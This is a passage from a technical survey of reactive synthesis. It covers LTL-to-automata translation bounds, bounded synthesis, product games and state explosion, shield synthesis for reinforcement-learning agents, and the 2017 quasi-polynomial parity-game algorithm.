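The exact match requires acceptance on transitions in both automata. If the nondeterministic automaton has accepting states instead, the proved minimum is the number of history trees for m − 1 states, which is 305 for m = 5 and about 2 billion for m = 10. No equally tight bound is known when the deterministic automaton has to be state-based (Casares 2025, *Transition-based vs stated-based acceptance for automata over infinite words*).

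So Piterman's bound is close to optimal in that both it and the lower bound are 2 to the power of a constant times m log m, but at m = 10 they differ by a factor of about a million. Colcombet and Zdanowski's worst case is also an unusual automaton, with a separate letter for every possible set of transitions among its states. For m = 5 there are 2^50 such letters, and a formula would need 50 propositions to distinguish them. The automaton for a formula with three propositions reads only eight letters, and its deterministic equivalent may be far smaller than the bound.

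### Translating the formula directly

Safra's construction works for every nondeterministic Büchi automaton, including those not derived from a formula. Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018), in *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, consider this generality a practical weakness. Safra-based constructions are hard to implement efficiently, and they discard the formulas that gave the automaton's states their meaning. Esparza and colleagues translate LTL into deterministic automata without first building a nondeterministic one. The states of the resulting automata consist of formulas, so a program can merge two states when it recognises their formulas as equivalent.

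The translation keeps track of what remains to be satisfied. Take the rule that every request eventually leads to a grant:

ψ = G (request → F grant)

After a request without a grant, the remaining obligation is ψ ∧ F grant until a grant reduces it to ψ again. This gives two states, "nothing owed" and "grant owed".

The remaining formula cannot decide acceptance by itself, because a run in which the grant never comes stays at ψ ∧ F grant forever and never reaches "false". The translation therefore distinguishes two cases:

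- Grants occur infinitely often. Every request is then followed by a grant, so the automaton only has to check G F grant.
- Grants occur only finitely often. From some point on, F grant is false, and replacing it by "false" turns ψ into G ¬request. The automaton has to check that the run reaches a point at which nothing is owed and no request ever follows.

A simple deterministic automaton can check each case. The full automaton runs both checks in parallel and accepts if either succeeds. It needs no nondeterministic choice between the cases, because acceptance depends on the whole infinite run.

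For an arbitrary formula, the translation distinguishes cases according to which "eventually"-type subformulas hold infinitely often and which "always"-type subformulas hold from some point on. A formula of length n has at most 2^n cases, which together give a deterministic Rabin automaton with 2^(2^O(n)) states and at most 2^n pairs. According to Esparza and colleagues, the bounds proved for earlier direct translations of full LTL into such automata were no better than triply exponential. Their improved, doubly exponential bound is optimal because every deterministic automaton for the repeated-word property needs doubly exponentially many states.

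Another direct route first rewrites the formula. In the 1980s, Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck proved that every formula of LTL with past operators is equivalent to a conjunction of conditions of the form G F φ ∨ F G χ, where φ and χ refer only to the past. The request rule becomes "infinitely often, no earlier request is still waiting". This form suits deterministic automata because their states can record the relevant facts about the past, so they only have to check which of those facts recur. The old rewriting procedures were useless in practice because their output could grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. *An Efficient Normalisation Procedure for Linear Temporal Logic* (2020) gives a procedure that converts ordinary LTL to a similar normal form with only a single exponential increase in size, and derives from it a simple translation into deterministic Rabin automata.

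### Counting instead of determinizing

Bounded synthesis, a Safraless method, avoids Safra trees by using counters. It first translates the negated formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, whose accepting runs show a violation of the specification. The specification therefore holds if every run visits the accepting states, now called rejecting states, only finitely often. Read this way, the automaton is a universal co-Büchi automaton, and neither player has to guess a run because every run must meet this condition. *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives the automaton's size as 2^O(n), so the construction has involved only one exponential blowup so far.

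The method then strengthens "finitely often" to "at most K times" for a fixed K. For each automaton state, a counter records the largest number of rejecting visits on any run that currently ends there, or is blank if there is no such run. The controller loses if any counter exceeds K. This is a safety game, solvable in one backward pass. An automaton with m states gives at most (K + 2)^m combinations of counter values.

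If a controller exists, some K is always large enough. Suppose a correct controller has C memory states and the automaton has R rejecting states. Then K = C × R suffices. A run with more than C × R rejecting visits would visit the same rejecting state with the same controller memory twice. The environment could then repeat the moves in between forever and produce infinitely many rejecting visits, which a correct controller does not allow.

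*Towards Neural-Guided Program Synthesis for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) states that the K this argument requires is exponential in m in the worst case. Since m can itself be exponential in n, the number of counter combinations is again doubly exponential. *Synthesis from LTL Specifications with Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2012) uses the fact that a controller that wins with one cap also wins with every larger one, and that any such win gives a correct controller for the original formula. A tool can therefore save work by starting with a small K, raising it step by step, and stopping at the first success.

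If no controller exists, no K succeeds, and the tool would have to raise K to the worst-case bound before stopping. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (2022) describes two tools by Khalimov, Party/Kid and sdf, which therefore search in parallel for a winning strategy for the environment. They also represent whole sets of counter combinations as binary decision diagrams, a compressed format for Boolean functions, instead of listing the combinations one by one.

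A variant also fixes the number of memory states in the controller. It uses a constraint solver to find a controller of that size, together with bounds on the visits to rejecting states that prove the controller correct. *Synthesis of coordination programs from linear temporal logic* (2019) mentions BoSy and Acacia+ as practical tools based on bounded synthesis, and reports that the classical route had not proved viable in practice because its determinization and complementation steps are complicated.

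For shields with an explicit environment model, counting can nevertheless produce far more states than determinization. Take the robot's rule G F depotA. The negated rule says that from some point on the robot is never at depot A. Once its automaton has guessed that this point has been reached, it visits a rejecting state at every step the robot is away from the depot. The counter then measures how long the robot has been away, and the cap K is a deadline for its return. A round trip by way of depot B takes at least 76 steps, and the robot is away from depot A for 75 of them. With any K below 75, the robot loses the safety game although it can satisfy the specification. The rule for depot B needs another counter of the same size. Together the two counters can have up to 76 × 76 = 5,776 combinations of values for each state of the environment model, while the deterministic automaton for the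 robot's whole specification has four states. A larger grid would need a larger K, even with the same formula.

### Guesses that do no harm

A nondeterministic automaton can be used in games directly if it is history-deterministic, meaning that some rule can make each guess using only the input read so far and still produce an accepting run on every input the automaton accepts. The agent's side can follow this rule during the game, so the product game has the right winner. The automaton with the states w and c is not history-deterministic. To accept bbbb…, any rule has to move to c after some number of b's, but it then fails if the next letter is an a and only b's follow.

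History-deterministic automata can be much smaller than deterministic ones. Casares reports an exponential saving for some co-Büchi objectives, which require certain events to happen only finitely often. An algorithm can find the smallest history-deterministic co-Büchi automaton in polynomial time if acceptance is defined on transitions, but the problem is NP-complete if acceptance is defined on states. Prakash proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given parity automaton is history-deterministic, and *Resolving Nondeterminism with Randomness* (2025) builds on that proof.

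History-deterministic automata don't remove the doubly exponential worst case either. The automaton's states again serve as the controller's memory in the resulting parity game, so any history-deterministic parity automaton for the door-code specification must have about as many states as the controller needs, which is 2^(2^k) for codes of k bits.

A limit-deterministic automaton starts in a part that has no accepting states, where it may guess. It can then move to a deterministic part, which contains all the accepting states and which it never leaves. The automaton with w and c is limit-deterministic and, as the cart example showed, it fails against an adversary.

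It works against a random environment. Suppose that in each turn, until the cart has made its single trip, it makes the trip with probability one half. With probability one the trip eventually takes place, so the agent's side can safely wait for it before moving to c. The same reasoning applies to every finite Markov decision process. With probability one, the run eventually settles into a set of states that it keeps visiting and never leaves. If that set contains only b's, the agent's side can commit at that point.

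In *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) named the automata suitable for this purpose good-for-MDPs (Markov decision processes). *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) describes the requirement as a game against nature in which, for every MDP, having to guess must not lower the player's highest probability of producing an accepting run. Not every limit-deterministic automaton meets this requirement. Those that Esparza and colleagues construct can be used to compute probabilities because each accepting run contains only one guess. Hahn and colleagues also found suitable automata that are not limit-deterministic, and report that these may significantly benefit reinforcement learning.

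For a shield that guarantees progress with probability one, a limit-deterministic automaton replaces the parity condition with a much simpler Büchi condition. Esparza and colleagues note that translating LTL into such an automaton still takes doubly exponentially many states in the worst case. A shield that must guarantee progress in every possible run cannot rely on these automata.

### Automata that stay small

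All the bounds so far count states that an automaton could have. Schewe points out that usually only a fraction of them can be reached from the initial state, and that determinization programs tend to construct states only when they reach them. For a shield, a program can generate even fewer by keeping only the automaton states that occur together with some state of the environment model. In the door-code example with five-bit codes, if the model allows at most two registrations before a visitor arrives, there are 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 possible lists instead of 4.3 billion. If the model allows any number of registrations, all 4.3 billion lists remain possible.

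Many everyday rules don't need the determinization step, because one can write deterministic automata for them by hand. Here the automata have acceptance on states, and "→" counts as one operator in the length of the formula.

| Rule | Length of the formula | States of a deterministic automaton |
|---|---|---|
| p never happens: G ¬p | 3 | 2 |
| p happens again and again: G F p | 3 | 2 |
| From some point on, p always holds: F G p | 3 | 2 |
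| Every request leads to a grant: G (request → F grant) | 5 | 2 |
| The robot visits each of ten depots again and again | 39 | 11 |
| Ten clients make requests, and each request leads to a grant for that client | 59 | between 1,024 and 11,264 |

The ten depots need so few states because the automaton can check for them one at a time, in a fixed order. With ten clients, it has to track which of them are still waiting at every moment, and there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets. A nondeterministic automaton also needs at least 1,024 states, so determinization is not the cause. Suppose two different sets of waiting clients could lead to the same state on accepting runs. The automaton would then also accept if the requests that left one set waiting were followed by the grants meant for the other. In at least one of the two combinations, some client would wait forever, so each set needs its own state.

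A controller for the ten clients can be far smaller than the deterministic automaton. If it is allowed to serve one client at a time, it can grant them access in turn, whether or not they have asked, and needs only ten memory states. Bounded synthesis with a cap on the controller's size can search for such a controller directly, without first building a deterministic automaton with at least 1,024 states.

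## How large does the product with the environment model become?

The robot's automaton has only four states, so nearly all of the game's size comes from the environment model. Their product can be defined in a few lines, but it can have far more positions than a computer can store.

### Positions, moves and priorities

The environment model has a finite set of states. For each state x and each action a available there, it gives a non-empty set δ(x, a) of possible next states. Each state x also has a label L(x), the set of propositions that are true in it. The deterministic parity automaton has a rule τ, which gives the next automaton state τ(q, ℓ) for each automaton state q and label ℓ, and a priority c(q) for each q. The product game is then as follows:

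- A position is a pair (x, q) of a model state and an automaton state.
- At (x, q), the agent's side picks an action a and the environment picks a state x′ from δ(x, a). The game continues at (x′, τ(q, L(x′))).
- The position (x, q) has priority c(q).

*NL2RCtrl* (2026) uses the same pairs to compute controllers from requirements written in ordinary language. Since τ allows exactly one next automaton state, the automaton adds no choices, and each run of the model corresponds to exactly one play of the game.

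The product of a model with S states and an automaton with A states has at most S × A states, and it has at most A times as many moves as the model. Without a separate model, as Finkbeiner and Klein (2018) describe in *Reactive Synthesis: Towards Output-Sensitive Algorithms*, the automaton itself becomes the game once its steps are split into the two players' choices. The formula then has to describe the cart and the battery, and the automaton still has to keep track of them.

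In the robot example, S is 400 robot cells × 400 cart cells × 50 battery levels, or 8 million. Four automaton states give a bound of 32 million positions. But nothing matters after the robot has failed, so a program can merge all the failed positions into one. The other three automaton states give 24 million positions. In each of them, the robot has up to five actions and the cart up to four responses, so there are up to 480 million combinations to examine.

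### Why the environment model is usually the larger factor

A second cart can be in any of 400 cells, whatever the state of the first cart, the robot and the battery, so it multiplies the number of positions by 400. A third depot adds only one state, "seek C", to the automaton.

| Carts | Depots | Model states | Positions in the product game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 million | 24 million |
| 1 | 3 | 8 million | 32 million |
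| 2 | 2 | 3.2 billion | 9.6 billion |
| 2 | 3 | 3.2 billion | 12.8 billion |
| 3 | 2 | 1.28 trillion | 3.84 trillion |

With two carts, adding a third depot makes the game one-third larger, while adding a third cart makes it 400 times as large. One byte per position is enough to record which of the five actions the shield permits, so the table takes 24 megabytes for one cart, 9.6 gigabytes for two, and 3.84 terabytes for three.

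The state set of a combined system is generally the Cartesian product of its components' state sets, as *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023) defines it. A model with k variables that take v values each has S = v^k states, a growth known as state explosion. In *Solving Two-Player Games under Progress Assumptions*, Schmuck, Thejaswini and colleagues (2023) observe that game graphs for physical systems tend to be very large while their specifications are rather simple. The rule about ten clients is an exception, because it needs an automaton with at least 1,024 states, which could easily exceed the size of a small model.

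Many positions can never occur, and a program that starts from the initial position and follows the possible moves never builds them. Suppose the robot starts at depot A with a full battery. Each move uses one level of charge, so the battery level shows how many moves the robot has made since it was last at a depot. That number limits how far it can be from that depot. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, both depots have the same colour, so the number also determines the colour of the robot's cell. And while the automaton is in "seek B", the last depot must have been A. These constraints leave about 4.8 million positions, a fifth of the original number. A second cart still multiplies this by about 400. Computing the shield during operation can reduce the number further by considering only positions near the current one.

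### Storing sets of positions

Instead of listing positions one by one, a program can encode each position as a string of bits and store a whole set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph of yes-or-no questions about the bits. To test whether a position is in the set, the program follows the answers until it reaches "true" or "false". The diagram omits questions that make no difference and shares identical parts. For example, the set of positions with some charge left needs six questions, one for each bit of the battery level, whether there is one cart or ten. The product fits this format well because a program only has to add one variable for the automaton state, as *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) does.

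The diagram's size depends on the order of the questions. Suppose ten bits encode the robot's cell, ten encode the cart's, and the set contains the positions in which the two cells are equal. If the questions alternate between corresponding bits, the diagram has 30 nodes. If all the robot's bits come first, it has 3,069, because after those bits it needs a separate node for each of their 1,024 possible values. *Iterative Variable Reordering* (2020) notes that the same function can have linear size in one order and exponential size in another. Finding the best order is NP-hard, and for some functions no good order exists. The standard example is the middle bit of the product of two binary numbers, which is a problem for models whose physics involves multiplication.

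BDDs were nevertheless the standard tool in synthesis for a long time. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) reports that every entry in the 2014 and 2015 synthesis competitions used them, except its authors' own, although model checking had largely switched to other solvers. Solving a game requires repeatedly checking whether *some* action works for *every* response, and BDDs support both kinds of quantifier directly. But *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (2015) lists the growing size of the diagrams as a limit on these tools. No encoding can help in every case, because solving a game from a compact description takes exponential time in the worst case, even for safety objectives.

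### Cutting a continuous system into cells

A real robot has a continuous position and velocity, so its model has infinitely many states. The usual remedy is to cut the state space into a grid of cells and play the game on the cells. The agent's side picks an action, and the environment picks any cell that the system could reach from some point of the current cell. With g cells per dimension and k dimensions there are g^k cells:

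| Dimensions | g = 10 | g = 20 | g = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1 million |
| 6 | 1 million | 64 million | 1 trillion |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 4.1 × 10^15 | 10^24 |

A drone model has twelve dimensions if it includes position, velocity, orientation and angular velocity. Halving the cell width in every dimension then multiplies the number of cells by 2^12 = 4,096. The product with the automaton has A times as many states as there are cells. *Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games* (2021) presents a fast method for omega-regular objectives but names uniform grids as a possible bottleneck in high dimensions.

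Synthesis time depends on more than the number of cells. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for synthesizing safety shields. The tool took 218 seconds for a ball that the agent must keep bouncing by hitting it, using 1300 × 550 × 2 = 1,430,000 cells. It took 1,430 seconds for a voltage converter with only 136,800 cells, at least partly because the converter's behaviour is more random and the tool ran 20 simulations from each sampled state instead of one.

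### What a coarser model gives up

Making the cells larger reduces their number. If the model still includes every transition that the real system can make, it is an over-approximation, and a shield that is safe in the model is safe in reality. But with larger cells, such a shield may not exist. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2024) gives the example of a point that circles an obstacle at a constant distance and never hits it. On a coarse square grid, each cell next to those touching the obstacle contains some point that leads into one of them, so the algorithm marks it unsafe. The algorithm then marks the neighbours of these cells, and continues until every cell on the grid is unsafe.

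Leaving out a variable removes a dimension from the state space. In a cart-pole system, where a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, a shield that only keeps the pole upright can ignore the cart's position and velocity. But if an omitted variable affects safety, the shield may permit dangerous actions. Uppaal Coshy sets each omitted variable to its initial value, so the user has to judge whether that is harmless.

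Finding the possible next cells can take a lot of computation, so many tools estimate them by sampling simulated transitions. For an earlier version of the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues report that synthesis took 19 minutes with sampling and 41 hours with an analysis guaranteed to find every successor. Sampling can miss a rare transition, in which case the model is no longer an over-approximation and the shield's guarantee becomes statistical. For the shields in the *Uppaal Coshy* study, Brorholt and colleagues saw no unsafe run in 10,000 trials per model, which gives 99% confidence that at least 99.47% of runs are safe.

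### Choosing better coordinates

The circling point is easy to handle in polar coordinates. Its distance from the centre never changes, so a grid of distances and angles separates the safe circles from the unsafe ones even if the cells are large. Brorholt and colleagues tested this idea on three systems. They computed a safety shield for each one in its original coordinates and in transformed ones:

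| System | New coordinates | Cells, before and after | Time, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding several obstacles | Angle and distance from the centre | 176,400 → 27,300 | 161 s → 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | Mechanical energy and velocity | 520,000 → 650 | 19 min → 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | Angle and a shifted angular velocity | 900 → 400 | 0.51 s → 0.24 s |

The grid sizes were chosen by eye so that the shields looked similar, and neither shield in a pair permits strictly more than the other. The ratios are therefore rough, though the factor of 800 for the ball would still be large after a sizable correction. Agents trained under the transformed shields did at least as well as those trained under the originals.

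The method depends on finding suitable coordinates. Energy works for the ball because it stays constant in flight. But pairing energy with height makes every cell unsafe, because the two don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling. Brorholt and colleagues knew of no useful constant for the cart-pole, so they ran three steps of the safety computation on a coarse grid and fitted a cubic curve to the resulting boundary. The transformation reduces g, but in all three cases the new grid has as many dimensions as the old one, so the number of cells still grows exponentially with k.

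### Splitting the shield among agents

When a system has several agents, one can compute a small shield for each instead of a large shield for all of them. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) tried this on a line of cars in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*. Each car except the front one has its own agent, which chooses an acceleration once a second and sees only its car's velocity, the velocity of the car ahead and the distance between them. That distance must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

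Without an assumption about the car behind, no shield exists for a car in the middle, because the car behind might crash into it and leave it unable to keep its distance from the car ahead. Assume-guarantee reasoning solves this problem. The rearmost car's shield guarantees that its car won't hit the next one, the next car's shield assumes this and gives the same guarantee to the car ahead of it, and so on. The order matters because if two shields each relied on the other's guarantee, the argument would be circular and could be wrong.

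Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a single joint shield for three cars after 12 hours, with less than 3% done. When they reduced the maximum distance to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for all nine agents in a line of ten cars.

The study gives no state counts, but a rough calculation helps explain the difference. If velocities have 16 values and distances have 200, one agent observes 16² × 200 = 51,200 combinations. Three cars together have 16³ × 200², or about 164 million, and ten cars have about 5.6 × 10^32.

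The other test was a chemical plant with ten connected storage units, each with an agent that sees only a clock and its own unit's volume. Some units can't avoid running empty if their suppliers run empty, so their shields assume that the suppliers keep some stock. Synthesis took less than a second.

Separate shields have to forbid actions that are safe only if the agents coordinate, some of which a joint shield could permit. People also have to find the guarantees, a task Brorholt and colleagues call an art. And splitting helps only if the pieces are much smaller than the whole. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides a map into regions and permits only the actions that every relevant regional shield allows. On one small obstacle course, this reduced the size from 37 states to 26 but increased the time from one second to two.

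All three studies by Brorholt and colleagues concern only safety, and splitting is harder for progress. For example, two robots may meet in a narrow corridor, each with a shield that guarantees progress assuming the other robot eventually makes way. If both wait forever, neither shield violates its guarantee, but neither robot makes progress.

### Loops in which progress never comes

An over-approximation contains every real run, so a progress guarantee that holds for all its runs also holds in reality. However, the additional runs often make such a guarantee impossible. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia et al., 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that always drives at 5 units per second and so covers 2.5 units in each half-second step. The cells are 4 by 5 units, so from some points the vehicle is still in the same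 cell one step later, and the model needs a transition from that cell to itself.

In the game, the environment can choose this transition forever, which keeps the vehicle in one cell even though the real vehicle never stops moving. This is harmless for a safety shield, since staying in a safe cell is safe. But if the vehicle has to reach a goal, the environment can win by repeating the loop. Using smaller cells can remove some of these loops, but it increases the number of cells, and longer loops through several cells may remain.

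Peper and colleagues delete a cell's loop once they have shown that every trajectory leaves the cell within a fixed number of steps. To show this, their program starts with the whole cell and repeatedly discards the part that the vehicle must have left, until nothing remains. When the dynamics are too complicated for this, they simulate trajectories from random starting points instead. If all of 100 trajectories leave, their formula gives 90% confidence that at least 97.7% of starting points lead out of the cell. The cell could still contain a small region in which the vehicle circles forever, so sampling can't provide a guarantee for every run.

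Another approach keeps the loop and adds an assumption that the environment won't use it forever. Schmuck and colleagues call a transition a live edge if the environment must take it infinitely often whenever the game visits its starting state infinitely often. With live edges, games in which the agent has to reach a target can still be solved in polynomial time, and parity games in quasi-polynomial time.

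The product construction can turn one live edge into a group of edges, of which only one has to recur. Suppose that an agent makes requests and the environment grants or refuses them. The grant is a live edge, so an agent that keeps asking gets infinitely many grants. The objective is to get two in a row. The automaton has to remember whether the environment granted the last request, so the product contains two copies of the grant, one after a refusal and one after another grant. The original assumption requires only that at least one of these copies recurs, so the environment can alternate between granting and refusing forever. Treating both copies as live edges would rule out this behavior and wrongly let the agent win just by asking repeatedly. Schmuck and colleagues prove that games with such grouped assumptions are NP-complete, even when the agent only has to reach a target.

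They also describe an assumption that carries over to the product and keeps the lower complexity: if the agent keeps using a certain controller within a certain region, it eventually reaches that controller's target. This assumption suits robots whose low-level controllers already steer reliably towards a destination. *Context-triggered Abstraction-based Control Design* (2023) derives such assumptions from the controllers.

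An older technique, described in *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008), adds a monitor to the model that tracks whether a measure of progress, such as the distance to the goal, is falling. If the measure can't fall forever, a loop in which it keeps falling and never rises can't occur in the real system. With the monitor, a suitable finite abstraction always exists, but someone has to find the measure, and S is multiplied by the number of monitor states.

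Much of this remains to be done for shields. Anand and colleagues assume that the transition graph is known. They describe a challenging direction for future work, which is to use abstractions that over-approximate for safety and under-approximate for liveness while still measuring how much the shield interferes.

### When the model has to be learned

If no model is available, a program can build one from observed transitions. For a shield to guarantee safety on every run, the model must include every transition that can occur, but it doesn't need exact probabilities. A missing transition can invalidate the shield because the environment can then respond in a way that is missing from the game. Observation alone can't show whether an unobserved transition is impossible or merely rare.

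Peper and colleagues instead bound the total probability of the transitions not yet seen. If c of the N observed transitions occurred exactly once, then with probability at least 1 − δ the unseen ones have a total probability of at most

c/N + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/N)

In their example, N is 10,000, c is 12 and δ is 0.05, which gives a bound of 0.0935. So even after 10,000 samples, up to 9% of the next observations could be of something new. Lowering the bound to 0.001 takes at least 85 million samples, even if no transition occurred exactly once. The bound also applies only to starting states drawn uniformly at random, but a trained agent may spend most of its time in a part of the state space with few samples.

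State explosion affects learning too. The robot's model has 8 million states with up to 20 combinations of action and response in each, or up to 160 million transitions to observe. Learning the cart's moves separately would be much easier, since there are only 1,520 ways to go from one cell of the grid to a neighbouring one. But the cart never drives into the robot, so its moves depend slightly on the robot's position. A model that treats them as independent would include collisions. The shield would then keep the robot away from every cell the cart could enter next, and if the cart can trap the robot in a corner, the winning region shrinks because of collisions that never happen.

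## How do the 2017 algorithms solve parity games in quasi-polynomial time?

After building the product game, a synthesis algorithm solves it by computing the winning region and a winning strategy. For N positions and d priorities, early algorithms took about N^d steps in the worst case. In 2017, five researchers reduced this to about N^(log₂ d + 6), so the exponent grows only logarithmically with d.

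A game with four positions is enough to follow the old algorithms and the new one:

| Position | Priority | Who moves | Possible next positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | environment | b or c |
| b | 2 | agent | a |
| c | 3 | agent | a or d |
| d | 4 | agent | a |

The agent's side has a choice only at c. If it always moves to d, it wins from every position, because the play consists of the loops a–b, with highest priority 2, and a–c–d, with highest priority 4. If it always moves back to a, the environment can win by choosing c every time, which makes 3 the highest recurring priority.

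### Algorithms before 2017

The winner needs no memory beyond the current position, so a strategy is a list with one move per position. To check the agent's strategy, a program can delete the agent's other moves and look for a cycle whose highest priority is odd. If the environment can reach such a cycle, it can repeat it forever and win. Otherwise the agent's strategy wins. This check puts the problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a program can check in polynomial time. The environment's winning strategies are equally short lists, so "no" answers have such proofs too, and the problem is also in coNP. Jurdziński showed in 1998 that it is in UP and coUP, where each answer has exactly one valid proof. If an NP-complete problem were in coNP, the two classes would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt, so parity games are probably not NP-complete.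 Emerson and Jutla asked in 1991 whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

Checking one strategy is quick, but a game with 100 two-way choices has 2^100 strategies. Zielonka's recursive algorithm avoids listing them. Suppose the highest priority in the game is even. The algorithm collects the positions with that priority and every position from which the agent's side can force a visit to them. It sets this region aside and calls itself on the rest, which has fewer priorities. If the agent's side wins everywhere in the rest, it wins the whole game, because every play either visits the highest priority infinitely often or eventually stays in the rest.

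If the environment wins some positions in the rest, it also wins them in the full game, because the agent cannot move from them into the region set aside. The algorithm removes these positions, along with any others from which the environment can force the play into them, and calls itself on what remains. If the highest priority is odd, the two sides swap roles.

In the example, the highest priority is 4, and the region set aside consists of d and c. Only a and b remain, and the environment's one remaining move from a leads to b. Priority 2 therefore recurs, so the agent's side wins from a and b, and hence everywhere. In general, the second call may still contain every priority, so each of the d levels may need up to N rounds, which gives the bound of about N^d.

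Jurdziński's small progress measures, from 2000, instead label each position with one counter for every odd priority. If the agent's side plays well, the counter bounds how often the play can still reach that priority before reaching a higher one. At position a, the counters for 3 and 1 are both 1, because the play can reach c once before d, and it is at a once before moving to something higher. No counter has to exceed the number of positions with its priority. The algorithm starts with every counter at zero and raises the labels until they are consistent with each other. If a position's label runs out of range, the environment wins there. With d priorities, each label has about d/2 counters, so there are roughly N^(d/2) labels to go through.

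Calude, Jain and colleagues describe in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time* how later work lowered the exponent to about d/3. For games with many priorities, an algorithm by Jurdziński, Paterson and Zwick was faster, taking N^O(√N) steps. This was the best general bound until Calude and colleagues published their own.

### A short summary of the play

For a game with N positions, Calude and colleagues summarize the play so far in about log N numbers. Recording the play until a position repeats, then checking the highest priority on the cycle, would also identify the winner, but the record may contain all N positions, and there are exponentially many possible records. Their algorithm may detect a favourable cycle late, but it needs far less memory.

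The summary describes what *An Ordered Approach to Solving Parity Games in Quasi Polynomial Time* (Fearnley, Jain and colleagues, 2017) calls even chains. An even chain is a list of visits to positions, in the order of the play but not necessarily consecutive. From each visit to the next, inclusive, the highest priority must be even. If a chain has more visits than the game has positions, it contains some position twice, and the play between those two visits is a cycle whose highest priority is even.

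The summary has slots numbered from 0. If slot i is not empty, the play contains an even chain of 2^i visits, and the slot stores only the highest priority from that chain's last visit onward. The chains don't overlap, and those in higher slots come earlier in the play. For a game with four positions, the top slot is slot 3, because a chain of 2^3 = 8 visits must repeat a position.

At the start, all slots are empty. Whenever the play reaches a position with priority p, the update works as follows:

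1. If p is even, find the lowest slot that is empty or holds an odd number.
2. Find the highest slot that holds a number smaller than p.
3. Write p into the higher of the slots found, and empty all slots below it. If steps 1 and 2 find nothing, leave the summary unchanged.

Step 1 works like carrying in binary addition. If slots 0 to i − 1 all hold even numbers, joining their chains and adding the new visit at the end gives a chain of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(i−1) + 1 = 2^i visits, the length that slot i requires. If only step 2 selects the slot, its chain stays the same, but p is now the highest priority since the chain ended.

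Suppose the agent's side always moves from c to d, and the environment chooses c, b, b, c and then b forever. Position a has priority 1 and never changes the summary, so the table leaves it out.

| Visit | Position | Priority | Slot 3 | Slot 2 | Slot 1 | Slot 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | c | 3 | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | d | 4 | – | – | – | 4 |
| 5 | b | 2 | – | – | 2 | – |
| 7 | b | 2 | – | – | 2 | 2 |
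| 9 | c | 3 | – | – | 3 | – |
| 10 | d | 4 | – | – | 4 | – |
| 12 | b | 2 | – | – | 4 | 2 |
| 14 | b | 2 | – | 2 | – | – |
| 16 | b | 2 | – | 2 | – | 2 |
| 18 | b | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | – |
| 20 | b | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 22 | b | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |

At visit 9, the odd priority 3 overwrites the 2 in slot 1 and deletes the chain in slot 0. At visit 10, the higher even priority 4 lets the chain in slot 1 grow again. The final chain consists of visits 3, 5, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 and 22, one to d and seven to b. The play had already completed a favourable cycle, a–c–d–a, at visit 4, 18 visits before the summary proved that one existed.

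### Why the summary identifies the winner

If the environment has a winning strategy, it has one that depends only on the current position. Under such a strategy, no cycle whose highest priority is even can occur, because the agent's side could repeat the cycle forever and win. The top slot therefore stays empty.

Conversely, every play that the agent's side wins eventually fills the top slot. In such a play, the highest priority that recurs forever, q, is even. After the last visit to any higher priority, the sum of 2^i over all slots i that hold an even number of at least q increases by at least 1 from one visit to q to the next. The highest slot i that changes between the two visits did not count toward the sum before and ends up holding q, which adds 2^i. Changes in the slots below it can reduce the sum by at most 1 + 2 + … + 2^(i−1) = 2^i − 1. Because the sum keeps increasing, the top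 slot must eventually fill. In the table, q is 2, and from visit 10 on the sum is 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. *A short proof of correctness of the quasi-polynomial time algorithm* (Gimbert and Ibsen-Jensen, 2017) shortened the correctness proof by treating the summary as a binary counter throughout.

The summary can be misleading if neither side plays a winning strategy. Suppose the agent would always move from c back to a, which is a losing strategy, but the environment chooses b eight times in a row. The top slot still fills. This does no harm, because the algorithm uses the summary to define a new game and then solves that game assuming best play on both sides.

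### From summaries to a running time

Each position of the new game pairs a position of the parity game with a summary. The agent's side wins as soon as the top slot fills, so this is a reachability game, and one backward pass solves it in time proportional to its number of moves. Bounded synthesis has to find a large enough cap K, but here about log N slots are always enough.

The running time therefore depends on the number of summaries. Calude and colleagues let the two players alternate, so a position counts as repeated only if the same player moves from it both times, and a chain needs more than 2N visits. The top slot then has the number ⌈log N⌉ + 2, which leaves at most log N + 3 slots below it. Each of these is empty or holds one of d priorities, which takes at most log d + 1 bits. The number of summaries is therefore at most

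2^((log N + 3)(log d + 1)) = 8 × d³ × N × N^(log d) ≤ 8 × N^(log d + 4),

because d never has to exceed N. Multiplying by N positions and two possible players gives 16 × N^(log d + 5) positions in the new game. Each has at most N moves, so the backward pass takes O(N^(log d + 6)) steps.

The table compares the exponents of N, ignoring the constants that the older bounds add to theirs.

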